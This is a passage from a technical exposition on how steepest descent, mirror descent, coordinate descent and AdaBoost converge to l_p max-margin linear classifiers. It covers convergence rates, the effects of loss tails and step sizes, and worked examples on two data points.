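The largest margin equals the minimum of ‖u‖_q over points u in the hull. *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins* (2014) states this for l_2. Yu proves the version with an intercept for any norm, and the same argument works here. The smallest score over the examples is also the smallest over the hull, so the largest margin is the maximum over w, with ‖w‖_p ≤ 1, of the minimum over u of w·u. The minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum and minimum. For a fixed u, the maximum of w·u is ‖u‖_q by the definition of the dual norm, which leaves the minimum of ‖u‖_q over the hull.

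The largest l_p margin is the radius at which an l_q ball growing from the origin first touches the hull. For the two points, the hull is the segment from (1, 2) to (4, 1). When p = 1, the ball is a square and first touches the segment at (1.75, 1.75), a quarter of the way along. The ball is a disc for p = 2 and a diamond for p = infinity, and both first touch the segment at z2 = (1, 2). The largest margins for p = 1, 2 and infinity are therefore 1.75, 2.236 and 3.

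At the best w and u, both inequalities above become equalities. Equality in the first means that α_i can be positive only for support vectors. At p = 1, z1 has α = 1/4 and z2 has α = 3/4. At p = 2 and p = infinity, z2 has all the weight, and removing z1 from the training set would leave the classifier unchanged. Equality in the second means, for 1 < p < infinity, that

w_i is proportional to sign(u_i)|u_i|^(q−1),

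which is the formula that turns a gradient into a steepest-descent step, with the sign reversed. As p rises from 1 to 1.63, the nearest point slides along the segment from (1.75, 1.75) to (1, 2). The exponent q − 1 falls at just the rate needed to keep w in the direction (1, 3).

The inequality also gives a way to check an approximate answer. Any separator gives a lower bound on the largest margin and any point in the hull gives an upper bound, so if the two are close, the separator is nearly optimal. If the hull contains the origin, the upper bound is zero and no separator exists. Adding a third point at (−1, −1) therefore makes the data inseparable, because the weighted average of z1, z2 and the new point, with weights 1/11, 3/11 and 7/11, is (0, 0).

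### With an intercept

Support vector machines usually have an intercept that does not count towards the norm of w. The largest margin is then half the distance between the convex hull of the positive examples and that of the negative examples. Bennett and Bredensteiner (2000), in *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers*, use this geometry for both the l_2 and l_1 versions. Ishibashi and colleagues remove the intercept from the problem by replacing the data with half the difference between each positive example and each negative example.

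For the positive example (4, 1) and the negative example (−1, −2), there is only one such difference, and half of it is (2.5, 1.5). With a free intercept, the l_1 solution is (1, 0), with margin 2.5 and the boundary at x_1 = 1.5. This classifier uses only the first input, whereas the l_1 classifier without a free intercept uses both. The l_2 solution is (5, 3), with margin 2.92, and the l_infinity solution is still (1, 1), with margin 4.

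Appending a 1 to every input does not have this effect, because the intercept then counts towards the norm. Under l_1 the best classifier for these two examples is still (1, 3), with an intercept of zero. Ishibashi and colleagues show that for l_2 a similar shortcut, which appends a constant as large as the longest input, can reduce the margin, measured relative to the size of the inputs, by up to half. They warn that even a constant factor might significantly affect predictions in practice.

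### Sparse weights and equal weights

The contrast between the norms is sharper with more inputs, as in a single example with 101 inputs, z = (10, 1, 1, …, 1). With only one example, the best w is the steepest step for the gradient −z. Under l_1, all the weight goes on the first input. Under l_infinity, all 101 weights are equal, so the first input contributes only 10 of the total score of 110. Under l_2, the weights are in the ratio 10 to 1, and the first input contributes half of the score.

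The classifiers also do badly in each other's norms. The equal-weight classifier has an l_1 margin of 110/101 ≈ 1.09, while the best possible is 10. The single-weight classifier has an l_infinity margin of 10, while the best possible is 110.

With more examples, an l_1 classifier may need more than one weight. The l_1 solution for z2 alone is (0, 1), but it scores only 1 on z1, and the solution for both points uses both weights. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region. Counting the constraints that meet at such a corner shows that an l_1 max-margin solution there has no more nonzero weights than support vectors. With 100 examples and 10,000 inputs, at least 9,900 of its weights are zero. The same count for l_infinity shows that at least 9,901 weights share the largest absolute value, though their signs may differ. Neither count depends on whether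 most of the inputs are relevant. Gentile links margins that divide by a weight norm near l_1 to problems where most inputs are irrelevant, such as many in language processing.

### When the best direction is unique

For 1 < p < infinity, separable data have exactly one max-margin direction. Suppose two different vectors both solve the shortest-separator problem. Their midpoint also scores at least 1 on every example, because its scores are averages of theirs. But the l_p ball has no flat parts for these values of p, so the midpoint of two different vectors of equal length is strictly shorter than either, which contradicts the assumption that they were the shortest.

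For p = 1 and p = infinity, the ball has flat sides, and the midpoint of two classifiers can be just as long as they are. Under l_1, this happens when two inputs are identical in every training example. If the only example is (1, 1), then (1, 0), (0, 1) and every weighted average of them have margin 1, whereas any p strictly between 1 and infinity would split the weight equally. Under l_infinity, an input that is zero in every example leaves its weight undetermined, just as it does in a step of sign descent. The tied classifiers agree on the training data but can disagree on a new example where that input is not zero. Exact ties are unusual when inputs are continuous measurements, but word counts and yes/no answers produce them easily.

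For the two points, the solutions for p = 1 and p = infinity happen to be unique. When several directions tie for the maximum margin, the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues still guarantees that the margin of the trained weights approaches that maximum, but it does not determine which of the tied directions training approaches, or guarantee that the direction converges at all.

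## Why does steepest descent reach the largest margin, and how fast?

Let γ be the largest l_p margin on the data. For every unit of length that steepest descent adds to the weights, it divides the loss by at least e^γ, apart from a correction for step size. Because the loss falls this fast, the smallest score must grow by at least γ per unit of length in the long run. No classifier's smallest score can exceed γ per unit of length, so the margin of the trained weights must approach γ.

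Gunasekar and colleagues proved this for any norm, on four conditions:

- some w separates the training data;
- the loss is exponential;
- the optimiser takes unnormalised steps, using the gradient over the whole training set;
- each step size η_t is at most a fixed cap η_+ and at most 1/(B²L(w_t)), where B is the largest dual norm of any example.

From any starting point, the l_p margin of w_t then tends to γ. If only one direction attains γ, the direction of w_t converges to it. The proof strategy comes from Telgarsky, who used it for coordinate descent, the case p = 1. Gunasekar and colleagues added a lemma about gradients that holds in every norm.

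### The duality lemma

The lemma bounds the gradient's dual norm from below by the loss:

‖∇L(w)‖_q ≥ γ L(w) for every w.

With the exponential loss, the negative gradient is Σ e^(−w·z_i) z_i. Let v be a max-margin classifier with ‖v‖_p = 1, so that v·z_i ≥ γ for every example. The inner product of v with the negative gradient is then at least γ Σ e^(−w·z_i) = γL(w). Since v has norm 1, the gradient's dual norm is also at least γL(w). Gunasekar and colleagues derive the lemma from Fenchel duality, a general theorem of convex analysis. Nacson and colleagues give the shorter argument used here for l_2, and it works unchanged for other norms.

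The lemma also follows from the geometry of the convex hull of the examples. Dividing the negative gradient by the loss gives a weighted average of the examples, with weight e^(−w·z_i)/L(w) on example i. This average lies in the hull, so its l_q norm is at least γ, the smallest l_q norm of any point there. For the two points z1 = (4, 1) and z2 = (1, 2), both weights are 1/2 at w = 0, and the average is (2.5, 1.5). Its l_2 norm is 2.92, which is larger than γ = 2.24. During training, the weight shifts to the examples with the lowest scores.

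The gradient's dual norm is also at most B L(w), so the gradient and the loss shrink together, within constant factors.

### From the loss to the margin

Write L_t for the loss at step t and G_t for the gradient's dual norm. An unnormalised step has length η_t G_t and a first-order decrease of η_t G_t². The curvature of the exponential loss is at most B²L_t at the start of the step, so

L_(t+1) ≤ L_t − η_t G_t² + ½ η_t² B² L_t G_t².

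This uses the curvature at the starting point for the whole step, which is valid only if the loss never rises above L_t during the step. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that it doesn't by showing that such a rise would contradict the limit on η_t.

Since 1 + x ≤ e^x, the bound also has a multiplicative form:

L_(t+1) ≤ L_t exp(−η_t G_t²/L_t + ½ B² η_t² G_t²).

The example with the smallest score contributes e^(−score) to the loss, and this is no more than the whole loss. The smallest score is therefore at least −log L_t. Chaining the bound over all the steps so far and taking logarithms gives

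min_i w_t·z_i ≥ Σ η_u G_u²/L_u − ½B² Σ η_u² G_u² − log L_0.

By the duality lemma G_u/L_u is at least γ, so the first sum is at least γS_t, where S_t = Σ η_u G_u is the total length of the steps. Collect the other two terms into C_t = ½B² Σ η_u² G_u² + log L_0. The weights themselves cannot be longer than the starting weights plus all the steps, so ‖w_t‖_p ≤ ‖w_0‖_p + S_t. Once γS_t exceeds C_t, dividing the score by the length gives

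γ_p(w_t) ≥ (γS_t − C_t) / (‖w_0‖_p + S_t).

If S_t grows without limit while C_t stays below some fixed number, the right-hand side tends to γ. The margin cannot exceed γ, so it must tend to γ too.

With infinitesimally short steps from w = 0, the sum in C_t vanishes and log L_0 is just log n, where n is the number of examples. The result is then

γ_p(w) ≥ γ − (log n)/‖w‖_p.

With 1,000 examples, weights of length 100 have a margin within 0.07 of the largest, whatever the norm. The speed at which training approaches the largest margin therefore depends mainly on how quickly the weights grow.

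### What the step size has to satisfy

The step-size limit 1/(B²L_t) makes the quadratic term in the bound at most half of the linear one, so each step lowers the loss by at least ½η_t G_t². The total decrease cannot exceed L_0, so Σ η_t G_t² ≤ 2L_0. Since η_t ≤ η_+, it follows that Σ η_t² G_t² ≤ 2η_+ L_0, which keeps C_t below a fixed constant.

The theorem as printed is false because it requires only the looser of the two limits. One counterexample uses the examples (1, 5) and (1, −1), which the direction (1, 0) separates, and a cap of 100. At w = 0 the other limit is 1/52, so the printed theorem allows η = 100 for gradient descent. The first step goes to (200, 400), where the second example scores −200 and the loss is e^200. The gradient there is so large that the next step lands at about 10^89 times (1, −1), which misclassifies the first example by even more. Every later step overshoots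 further in the opposite direction, and the weights never separate the data.

The theorem also needs the step sizes to add up to infinity, a condition its statement leaves out. If η_t halves at every step, S_t stays finite and the weights converge to a point whose margin need not be the largest. When the step sizes do add up to infinity, G_t must come arbitrarily close to zero, because Σ η_t G_t² is finite. By the duality lemma, the loss also comes arbitrarily close to zero, and because it never rises, it tends to zero. The weights must then grow without limit, and so must S_t. Any fixed step size within the limits meets this condition.

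### Three paths on the two points

The theorem establishes where training ends but little about the path it takes. For z1 and z2, we can work out the path exactly by taking infinitesimally short steps from w = (a, b) = (0, 0).

Sign descent is the simplest case. The weights stay on the line a = b, so the l_infinity margin equals its maximum of 3 from the first step. This is because the best direction for this data happens to be the one in which sign descent starts.

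Coordinate descent follows the line b = 3a − log 3 once a has reached (log 3)/3. On this line e^(−w·z2) is three times e^(−w·z1), so z1 has weight 1/4 in the average and z2 has weight 3/4. The average is (1.75, 1.75), the point of the hull that is nearest to the origin in l_infinity distance, and the duality lemma holds with equality. The smallest score is the one on z2. At l_1 length c, the margin is

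1.75 − (log 3)/(4c) ≈ 1.75 − 0.275/c.

The direction tends to (1, 3), but the line misses the origin, and only the growing length makes the offset less important.

Gradient descent starts in the direction (5, 3) and turns towards the max-margin direction, (1, 2). Let r be the ratio of e^(−w·z1) to e^(−w·z2), which falls from 1 towards 0 as z1's score rises further above z2's. The two partial derivatives give d(b − 2a)/dr = 7/(1 + 11r). Integrating from r = 1 to r = 0 shows that b − 2a falls from 0 towards −(7/11) log 12 ≈ −1.58, so the path approaches the line b = 2a − 1.58, which is parallel to the max-margin direction.

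The offset comes from the early steps. Every gradient step adds some of z1 and some of z2 to the weights. The contribution of z2 grows forever, but z1's share of the gradient dies out, so its contribution over the whole of training is only 0.226·z1, which later steps never remove. By contrast, an explicit limit on the l_2 length would produce the vector with the lowest loss at that length, and as the length grows, these vectors approach the line b = 2a itself exponentially fast.

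Gradient descent proceeds as follows with actual steps of η = 1/34, the largest fixed step size that the limit allows at w = 0.

| Steps | Loss | b/a | Share of the largest l_2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.00067 | 1.31 | 98.2% |
| 1 million | 0.000007 | 1.49 | 99.2% |
| 10^12 | 7 × 10^(−12) | 1.73 | 99.8% |

The ratio b/a should end at 2. It reaches 1.9 after about 10^34 steps.

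### Why a fixed step size is so slow

With a fixed η, each step lowers the loss by at least ½ηG_t², which is at least ½ηγ²L_t². So 1/L_t rises by at least ½ηγ² per step, and the loss after t steps is at most 2/(ηγ²t). Each halving of the loss requires doubling the number of steps. The scores and the length of the weights equal log(1/L_t) up to constant factors, so they grow only like log t.

Nacson and colleagues carried the proof of the theorem through with these estimates, for steepest descent in any norm. Starting from zero with a fixed η of at most 1/(B²L_0), the gap satisfies

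γ − γ_p(w_t) ≤ B(1 + log L_0) / log(½ηγ²t)

once the logarithm is positive. Halving this bound means doubling the logarithm, which roughly squares the number of steps: from a thousand to a million, and then to a million million. The bound is loose on the two points. After a million steps of gradient descent it allows a gap of 0.62, and the actual gap is 0.018.

For gradient descent, Soudry and colleagues give a more exact description. The weights are

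w_t = ŵ log t + ρ_t,

where ŵ is the shortest vector that scores at least 1 on every example, (0.2, 0.4) for the two points. The remainder ρ_t stays bounded for almost all datasets. In the exceptional ones, some support vector has zero weight in the hull point that determines the margin, and the remainder can grow, but no faster than log log t. Dividing by the length, which grows like log t, gives a distance of order 1/log t between the direction of w_t and its limit. The margin gap is also at most of order 1/log t.

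Soudry and colleagues construct data on which these rates are tight, so the logarithm cannot be removed in general. The gap can close faster on particular data. When z2 is the only support vector, the l_2 margin is √5 times the cosine of the angle between w and (1, 2), and for small angles the gap is proportional to the square of the angle. On the two points, the gap therefore shrinks like 1/(log t)². With several support vectors, a constant remainder usually gives them unequal scores, and the lowest score then falls short by a fixed amount, which leaves a gap of order 1/log t, as on coordinate descent's path.

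Nacson and colleagues compared losses with heavier and lighter tails than the exponential, and none in the family they studied gave gradient descent a better rate than 1/log t at a fixed step size.

### Longer steps

The logarithm comes from the shrinking gradient, so one remedy is to increase the step size as the loss falls, using η_t = ν_t/L_t. The step's length, ν_t G_t/L_t, then lies between ν_tγ and ν_tB, so this is normalisation up to a constant factor, and it doesn't require knowing γ. These step sizes eventually exceed any cap η_+, so the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues doesn't cover them, but most of its proof still applies.

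What changes is the sum Σ η_u² G_u² in C_t, which no longer stays bounded. Suppose every example has dual norm at most 1. With a constant ν, the correction takes away at most a fraction ν/2 of the progress, so the margin is sure to reach only (1 − ν/2)γ in the long run. Telgarsky's result for coordinate descent has exactly this form. From w = 0, after enough steps to make the guarantee positive, the l_1 margin is at least

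γ(1 − ν/2) − (log n)/(tνγ).

A smaller ν brings the limit closer to γ but slows the approach. Reaching (1 − ν)γ takes at most 2(log n)/(νγ)² steps, so with ν = 1/2, reaching half of the largest margin takes at most 8(log n)/γ² steps. Telgarsky compares this with Yoav Freund's 1995 proof that boosting needs, in the worst case, at least some constant times (log n)/γ² rounds just to classify every training example correctly. In the worst case, reaching half of the largest margin therefore takes only a constant factor more steps than reaching any positive margin.

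To reach γ itself, Nacson and colleagues let ν shrink over time, with ν_t = 1/√(t+1). The total length of the steps then grows like √t, while the correction grows only like log t, so the gap is at most of order (log t)/√t in any norm. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2021 that gradient descent with a constant ν of at most 1 closes the l_2 gap at a rate of 1/t, which is faster than the 1/√t that Nacson and colleagues had described as optimal for finding the l_2 max-margin classifier.

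Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, extended the 1/t rate to steepest descent for 1 < p ≤ 2. They treat training as a game between two players. One player puts weights on the examples, favouring those with low scores, and the other picks a classifier to do well on that weighting. This is the same maximum and minimum that link the margin to the convex hull. Steepest descent with η_t = ν/L_t turns out to be a particular pair of strategies for the game. The margin gap is at most 4/γ² times the players' average regret, meaning how much worse they did on average than the best fixed choice in hindsight. With ν = (p − 1)/2, the regret bound gives

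γ − γ_p(w_t) ≤ (p − 1 + 4 log n) / ((p − 1)γ²t).

A constant ν thus reaches the full margin for these norms, so the missing fraction ν/2 was a weakness of the older proof. The bound gets worse as p falls towards 1. At p = 1.1 it requires almost ten times as many steps as at p = 2 for the same γ. The bound doesn't cover coordinate descent. It doesn't extend to sign descent either, because the proof requires the squared norm to curve upwards in every direction, and the l_infinity norm has flat sides. For norms with flat sides, the game analysis recovers only the rate of Nacson and colleagues.

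Wang and colleagues also prove a rate of 1/t² for a version of steepest descent with momentum and an extra gradient evaluation. The next table lists what each guarantee requires for 1,000 examples with dual norm at most 1 and a largest margin γ of 0.1. The same γ means a different margin in each norm, so the rows can be used to compare the strength of the guarantees but not to decide which norm is better.

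| Guarantee | Norm | Rate | Steps to half of γ | Steps to 99% of γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nacson and colleagues, shrinking ν | any | (log t)/√t | 2.2 million | 9 billion |
| Telgarsky, ν chosen for the target | l_1 | 1/√t | 5,500 | 14 million |
| Wang and colleagues, constant ν | l_2 | 1/t | 57,000 | 2.9 million |
| Wang and colleagues, with momentum | l_2 | 1/t² | 670 | 4,700 |

All of these are worst-case bounds, and actual training can be much faster. The second row does better than the third at half of γ because Telgarsky's bound has smaller constants, but worse at 99% of γ because its rate is slower. The ν in Telgarsky's bound also depends on the target, and aiming for a particular absolute gap requires knowing γ beforehand.

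Still faster methods exist for l_2, but they change the algorithm. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) proposes rescaling the weights during training to maximise the margin exponentially fast. Rescaling changes the gradient but not the classifier, so the method can increase the length of the weights faster than their usual log t growth.

### Stopping early

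Ordinary training stops after thousands or millions of steps, which is early given how slowly the margin converges with a fixed step size. Gradient descent on the two points makes no training errors from the first step onwards. But it labels the input (3, −2) as +1 for about 1.3 million steps before switching to −1, the label given by the l_2 max-margin classifier. By then the training loss is about 0.000005, so someone watching the loss would have had no reason to continue that long.

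A nearly maximal margin is also poor evidence that the direction has converged. At 10,000 steps the margin has reached 98% of its maximum, but b/a is still 1.31 instead of 2. The l_2 margin is flat near its maximum, so a small gap in the margin can go with a considerable error in direction. Likewise, Wang and colleagues' bound on the error in direction shrinks only like the square root of their bound on the gap.

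The classifier returned by early stopping depends on when training stops as well as on the norm. After one step, coordinate, gradient and sign descent have b/a ratios of 0, 0.6 and 1, but their limits are 3, 2 and 1, so coordinate descent goes from the smallest ratio to the largest. On the way, both coordinate and gradient descent pass through the direction (1, 1), which is sign descent's limit. Gradient descent reaches it after about 100 steps. Comparing gradient descent with sign descent at that point would show almost no difference, even though their limits classify (3, −2) differently.

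The starting weights also matter for longer than the theorem might suggest. Their influence fades only as the trained weights grow large relative to them, which happens slowly. Starting from zero, gradient descent's weights reach an l_2 length of only 5.4 after a million steps.

Soudry and colleagues argue that the slow convergence helps explain why continuing to train can help after the training error has reached zero, even while the validation loss is rising. For example, suppose we train on the two points and validate on (3, −2) and (5, −2), whose correct labels are both −1. After 100 steps gradient descent gets both wrong, and the average logistic loss on them is 2.2. After 2 million steps it gets (3, −2) right, but the average loss has risen to 3.4 because the weights have grown, making the classifier more confident in its wrong answer on (5, −2). The rising loss would have been a reason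 to stop, even though further training removed an error. Longer training helps here only because the max-margin classifier happens to be right about (3, −2). If the correct label for that point were +1, longer training would have added an error.

Nacson and colleagues also tried longer steps outside the linear setting. They trained a two-layer neural network on the MNIST handwritten digits for 3,000 full-batch steps. Normalised gradient descent reached a test error of 1.4%, against 1.91% for ordinary gradient descent. Normalisation may have lowered the error by bringing the network closer to a large-margin solution in the same number of steps, or by fitting the training data better. The experiment can't separate these two effects, because the training loss of ordinary gradient descent had stalled while that of the normalised version kept falling.

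## When do the loss, the step size or the algorithm change the answer?

Steepest descent reaches the largest l_p margin because the weights grow without limit, which makes the effect of early training negligible. It fails to reach that margin if the loss lets the weights stop growing or has too heavy a tail, or if the steps are too long. It can also fail if the algorithm rescales its steps using old gradients.

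### Squared loss

The squared loss, (w·x_i − y_i)², penalises an output for being too high as well as too low, so it is lowest when w·x_i equals the target y_i. With more weights than examples, there are usually infinitely many exact fits. Training moves the weights only a finite distance before it stops at one of them, so the early steps affect which one it reaches.

Gradient descent started from zero weights converges to the exact fit with the smallest l_2 norm. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights are too, and only one exact fit has this form. From any other start, gradient descent reaches the exact fit nearest to the start in l_2 distance. The step size makes no difference as long as training converges.

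By analogy, steepest descent under l_p should reach the exact fit nearest in l_p distance. Gunasekar and colleagues tested this for p = 4/3 on two equations with three unknowns:

w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1 and w_1 + 2w_2 = 10.

With a start at zero, the limit varied with the step size, and even with infinitesimal steps it was not the exact fit with the smallest l_(4/3) norm. The table gives numerical limits for this problem. In the third row, the first step goes to the lowest point along its direction and all later steps are infinitesimal.

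| Method | Limit | l_(4/3) norm |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible l_(4/3) norm | (0.00, 5.00, −4.00) | 7.58 |
| Steepest descent, p = 4/3, infinitesimal steps | (0.28, 4.86, −4.14) | 7.65 |
| Steepest descent, p = 4/3, one long first step | (0.48, 4.76, −4.24) | 7.72 |
| Gradient descent | (0.33, 4.83, −4.17) | 7.66 |

With the long first step, steepest descent under l_(4/3) ends with a larger l_(4/3) norm than gradient descent does.

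This happens because the exponent in the step formula, q − 1, is 3 for p = 4/3, so each step cubes the entries of the gradient. The entries of the exact fit with the smallest l_(4/3) norm are also the cubed entries of some weighted sum of the inputs. Each step has this form, but the sum of two steps generally doesn't, because adding cubes is not the same as cubing a sum. The first gradient here points along −(11, 21, 1) and later ones point in other directions, so the total depends on how far the optimiser moves in each step.

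### Mirror descent

Mirror descent avoids the problem by adding up the gradients first and taking the power afterwards. It uses a potential, a strictly convex function ψ of the weights, and applies the gradient step to ∇ψ(w) instead of to w. Sun, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Mirror Descent Maximizes Generalized Margin and Can Be Implemented Efficiently*, chose the p-th power of the l_p norm, ψ(w) = ‖w‖_p^p/p, for p > 1. Writing θ for ∇ψ(w), so that θ_i = sign(w_i)|w_i|^(p−1), the two methods are:

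- steepest descent: w_i ← w_i − η sign(g_i) |g_i|^(q−1) ‖g‖_q^(2−q);
- mirror descent: θ_i ← θ_i − η g_i, and then w_i = sign(θ_i) |θ_i|^(q−1).

At p = 2, steepest descent and mirror descent are both gradient descent. At other values of p, they take their first step from zero in the same direction and then follow different paths. For example, with the points z1 = (4, 1) and z2 = (1, 2), exponential loss and again p = 4/3, mirror descent with η = 0.1 first moves to (0.125, 0.027), where the gradient is −(3.20, 2.26). From there, steepest descent moves the second weight 0.35 times as far as the first, while mirror descent moves it 0.28 times as far.

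With squared loss, mirror descent from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest l_p norm. From another start it reaches the nearest exact fit, with nearness measured by the Bregman divergence,

D(w, w′) = ψ(w) − ψ(w′) − ∇ψ(w′)·(w − w′),

which is half the squared l_2 distance when p = 2. Gunasekar and colleagues prove this for any strongly convex potential and any step sizes that lead to an exact fit. Momentum changes the result if the algorithm adds it to w, but not if it adds it to θ and starts at the minimum of the potential.

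On separable data with exponential loss, both methods approach the l_p max-margin classifier. For mirror descent from zero, θ is a sum of the training examples with positive coefficients, so it is a multiple of some point u in their convex hull. The weights are always proportional to sign(u_i)|u_i|^(q−1), the form the max-margin classifier must have. As the scores grow, the examples with the lowest scores dominate the sum, and u approaches the hull point with the smallest l_q norm.

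Steepest descent applies the power to each gradient separately, but this hardly matters late in training. Dividing the negative gradient by the loss gives a point in the hull, and the margin can approach its maximum only if this point stays close to the one with the smallest l_q norm for nearly all of the distance travelled. For 1 < p < ∞ there is only one such point, so the steps are then nearly parallel and their sum points in nearly the same direction. The early steps pointed elsewhere, but their contribution is fixed while the weights keep growing.

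Sun and colleagues prove the result for mirror descent by adapting an argument from regression, where each sufficiently small step reduces the Bregman divergence to every exact fit. No finite weights minimise the exponential loss on separable data, so the proof compares the weights with a target that moves outwards along the limiting direction as they grow.

They also checked the prediction on 15 random points with 100 inputs each, training for 250,000 steps with four values of p. The table gives each classifier's margin in four norms, as a percentage of the largest margin among the four classifiers in that norm.

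| Mirror descent with | l_1.1 margin | l_2 margin | l_3 margin | l_10 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.1 | 100% | 77% | 63% | 40% |
| p = 2 | 88% | 100% | 97% | 72% |
| p = 3 | 74% | 95% | 100% | 88% |
| p = 10 | 62% | 84% | 93% | 100% |

Each of the four classifiers has a larger margin in its own norm than the other three do. These differences appear long before the theory guarantees them. With a fixed step size, the proven bound on the Bregman divergence between the current direction and its limit shrinks like 1/(log t)^(p−1), so at p = 1.1, log t must grow about a thousandfold to halve the bound.

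Sun and colleagues prefer mirror descent to steepest descent partly because each weight's update needs only its own gradient entry, whereas the unnormalised steepest-descent step also needs ‖g‖_q. This is convenient but saves little computation, since the norm takes only one pass over the gradient. Wang and colleagues instead use the potential ½‖w‖_p², for 1 < p ≤ 2. That update also needs a norm, but still takes time proportional to the number of weights. In *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent*, Sun, Gatmiry and colleagues (2023) extend the margin result to all homogeneous potentials and find that the choice of potential also affects the accuracy of neural networks.

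### The regularisation path

A third way to reach the same classifier doesn't depend on the choice of optimiser. The regularisation path consists of the weights that minimise the loss subject to ‖w‖_p ≤ c, for each bound c. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved that on separable data the direction of these weights approaches the l_p max-margin classifier as c grows, provided the loss falls fast enough.

An optimiser's path can coincide with the regularisation path or only share its limit. On the two points, coordinate descent and sign descent with infinitesimal steps follow the l_1 and l_infinity paths exactly, respectively. Gradient descent leaves the l_2 path after the start and eventually runs parallel to it.

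Gunasekar and colleagues discuss a version of coordinate descent that takes infinitesimal steps and averages over tied weights. With squared loss, it follows the l_1 regularisation path as long as no weight on that path reverses direction. If one does, coordinate descent leaves the path and may not return, so it can end at an exact fit whose l_1 norm is larger than necessary.

### How fast the loss must fall

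Rosset and colleagues' condition on the loss ℓ is that, for every ε between 0 and 1,

ℓ((1 − ε)u) / ℓ(u) → ∞ as u → ∞.

When two directions are scaled to the same length and one has a margin smaller by a fraction ε, that direction has the higher loss on its lowest-scoring example. For the exponential loss, the ratio of the two directions' losses on their lowest-scoring examples is e^(εu), where u is the larger of the two lowest scores. This ratio grows without bound as the length increases, so the direction with the larger margin eventually has the lower total loss. For the loss 1/u, the ratio is 1/(1 − ε) at every length, so the direction with the smaller margin can have the lower total loss at every length if it scores better on the other examples.

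Nacson and colleagues show that gradient descent can fail in the same way. They use a loss that equals 1/u for scores above 1 and 2 − u below, with the two examples (1, 0) and (0, 2). The l_2 max-margin direction is (2, 1). With infinitesimal steps, the weights satisfy

dw_1/dt = 1/w_1² and dw_2/dt = 1/(2w_2²),

so w_1³ grows like 3t and w_2³ like 1.5t. The ratio w_1/w_2 tends to the cube root of 2, about 1.26, instead of 2. For a loss with tail u^(−k), the same calculation gives a ratio of 2^(k/(k+2)). This is 1.78 for k = 10, and no finite k gives 2.

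The change is larger on z1 and z2, and it also occurs with algorithms other than gradient descent. The limits of b/a with infinitesimal steps from zero are as follows.

| Method | Exponential loss | Loss with tail 1/u |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | 3 | 0.92 |
| Gradient descent | 2 | 0.98 |
| Sign descent | 1 | 1 |

Under the heavier-tailed loss, all three methods end in nearly the same direction and label (3, −2) and (5, −2) as +1. For gradient descent, z1 keeps about a quarter of the total example weight in the gradient, although it is not a support vector of the l_2 max-margin classifier. With exponential loss, z1's share falls to zero.

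Nacson and colleagues prove that gradient descent approaches the l_2 max-margin direction for losses with super-polynomial tails, meaning that the slope shrinks faster than every power of 1/u. This covers the logistic loss as well as tails that shrink more slowly than an exponential, such as e^(−√u) and u^(−log u). The general theorem holds for almost all separable datasets, under a few regularity conditions on the loss. It also assumes that the loss tends to zero and that both the weights and the gradients converge in direction. For slopes with tails e^(−u^ν), they prove the result without these convergence assumptions when ν is above 1/4.

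Their tail theorem covers only l_2. For steepest descent under an arbitrary norm, their proof and that of Gunasekar and colleagues cover only the exponential loss, though Gunasekar and colleagues say that their result extends to other losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic. Telgarsky had already covered the logistic loss for l_1. For mirror descent with 1 < p < ∞, Sun and colleagues prove that the weights follow the direction of the regularisation path, if it has one, for any decreasing convex loss without a minimum. For exponential tails, that direction is the l_p max-margin classifier. Coordinate descent on a loss with a tail such as u^(−log u) probably also converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, since the regularisation path does, but none of these theorems proves it.

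Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), but without a penalty on the length of w, gradient descent on this loss doesn't lead to the largest margin. The loss is exactly zero once every score reaches 1, so training stops there. Sun and colleagues' 2023 paper illustrates this with three positive examples, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and starting weights (−1, −2, −3). With a step size of 2, gradient descent goes to (1, 0, −1) and then stops at (1, 2, 1). With a step size of 3, it goes to (2, 1, 0) and then stops at (2, 1, 3). These solutions have l_2 margins of 0.41 and 0.27, compared with 0.58 for (1, 1, 1), which is the max-margin direction under every l_p norm.

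### AdaBoost's long steps

AdaBoost is coordinate descent on the exponential loss, so one would expect it to reach the l_1 max-margin classifier. It can fail because of how it chooses the length of each step. In each round it goes to the lowest point of the loss along the chosen coordinate, which is called exact line search. When every voter answers +1 or −1, this length has a simple formula,

α = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

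where r, the voter's edge, is the weighted share of examples it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. AdaBoost weights each example in proportion to its current loss, so the largest edge equals the gradient's dual norm divided by the loss. By the duality lemma it is never below the largest margin γ. AdaBoost's steps therefore never become short, however small the loss is. In terms of the unnormalised step, η grows in inverse proportion to the loss and eventually exceeds any fixed cap, which the theorem for steepest descent forbids.

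Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire (2004), in *The Dynamics of AdaBoost*, built an example with eight voters and eight training examples on which AdaBoost fails to reach the maximum margin. Starting from zero, with a suitable choice among tied voters in the first few rounds, it converges to a cycle in which it picks voters 1, 3 and 2 in turn. Each has an edge of 0.618 when picked and receives a step of length 0.72, so the three have equal votes in the limit. Seven of the examples get two correct votes and one wrong one, so the margin is 1/3. The best possible margin is 3/8, which requires all eight voters, with votes in the proportions 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1.

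The edges over the cycle show why the step length matters. Averaged over the three rounds, voters 1, 2 and 3 each have an edge of 1/3, while voters 4, 5, 6 and 8 each have an edge of 4/9. But each long step changes the example weights so much that one of the first three voters has the largest edge in every round. Shorter steps would keep the example weights closer to their average, so the algorithm would also select the voters with the higher average edge. This fits Telgarsky's result for shortened steps.

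Earlier work had shown that AdaBoost still reaches at least half of the largest margin. Rudin and colleagues also show that the choice of voter matters, because in practice the routine that proposes voters may not find the best one. In a second case, with four training examples and five voters, AdaBoost reaches the largest margin of 1/2 if it always picks the best voter, but it can end in a cycle with a margin of 1/3 if it may pick any voter with an edge of at least 1/2.

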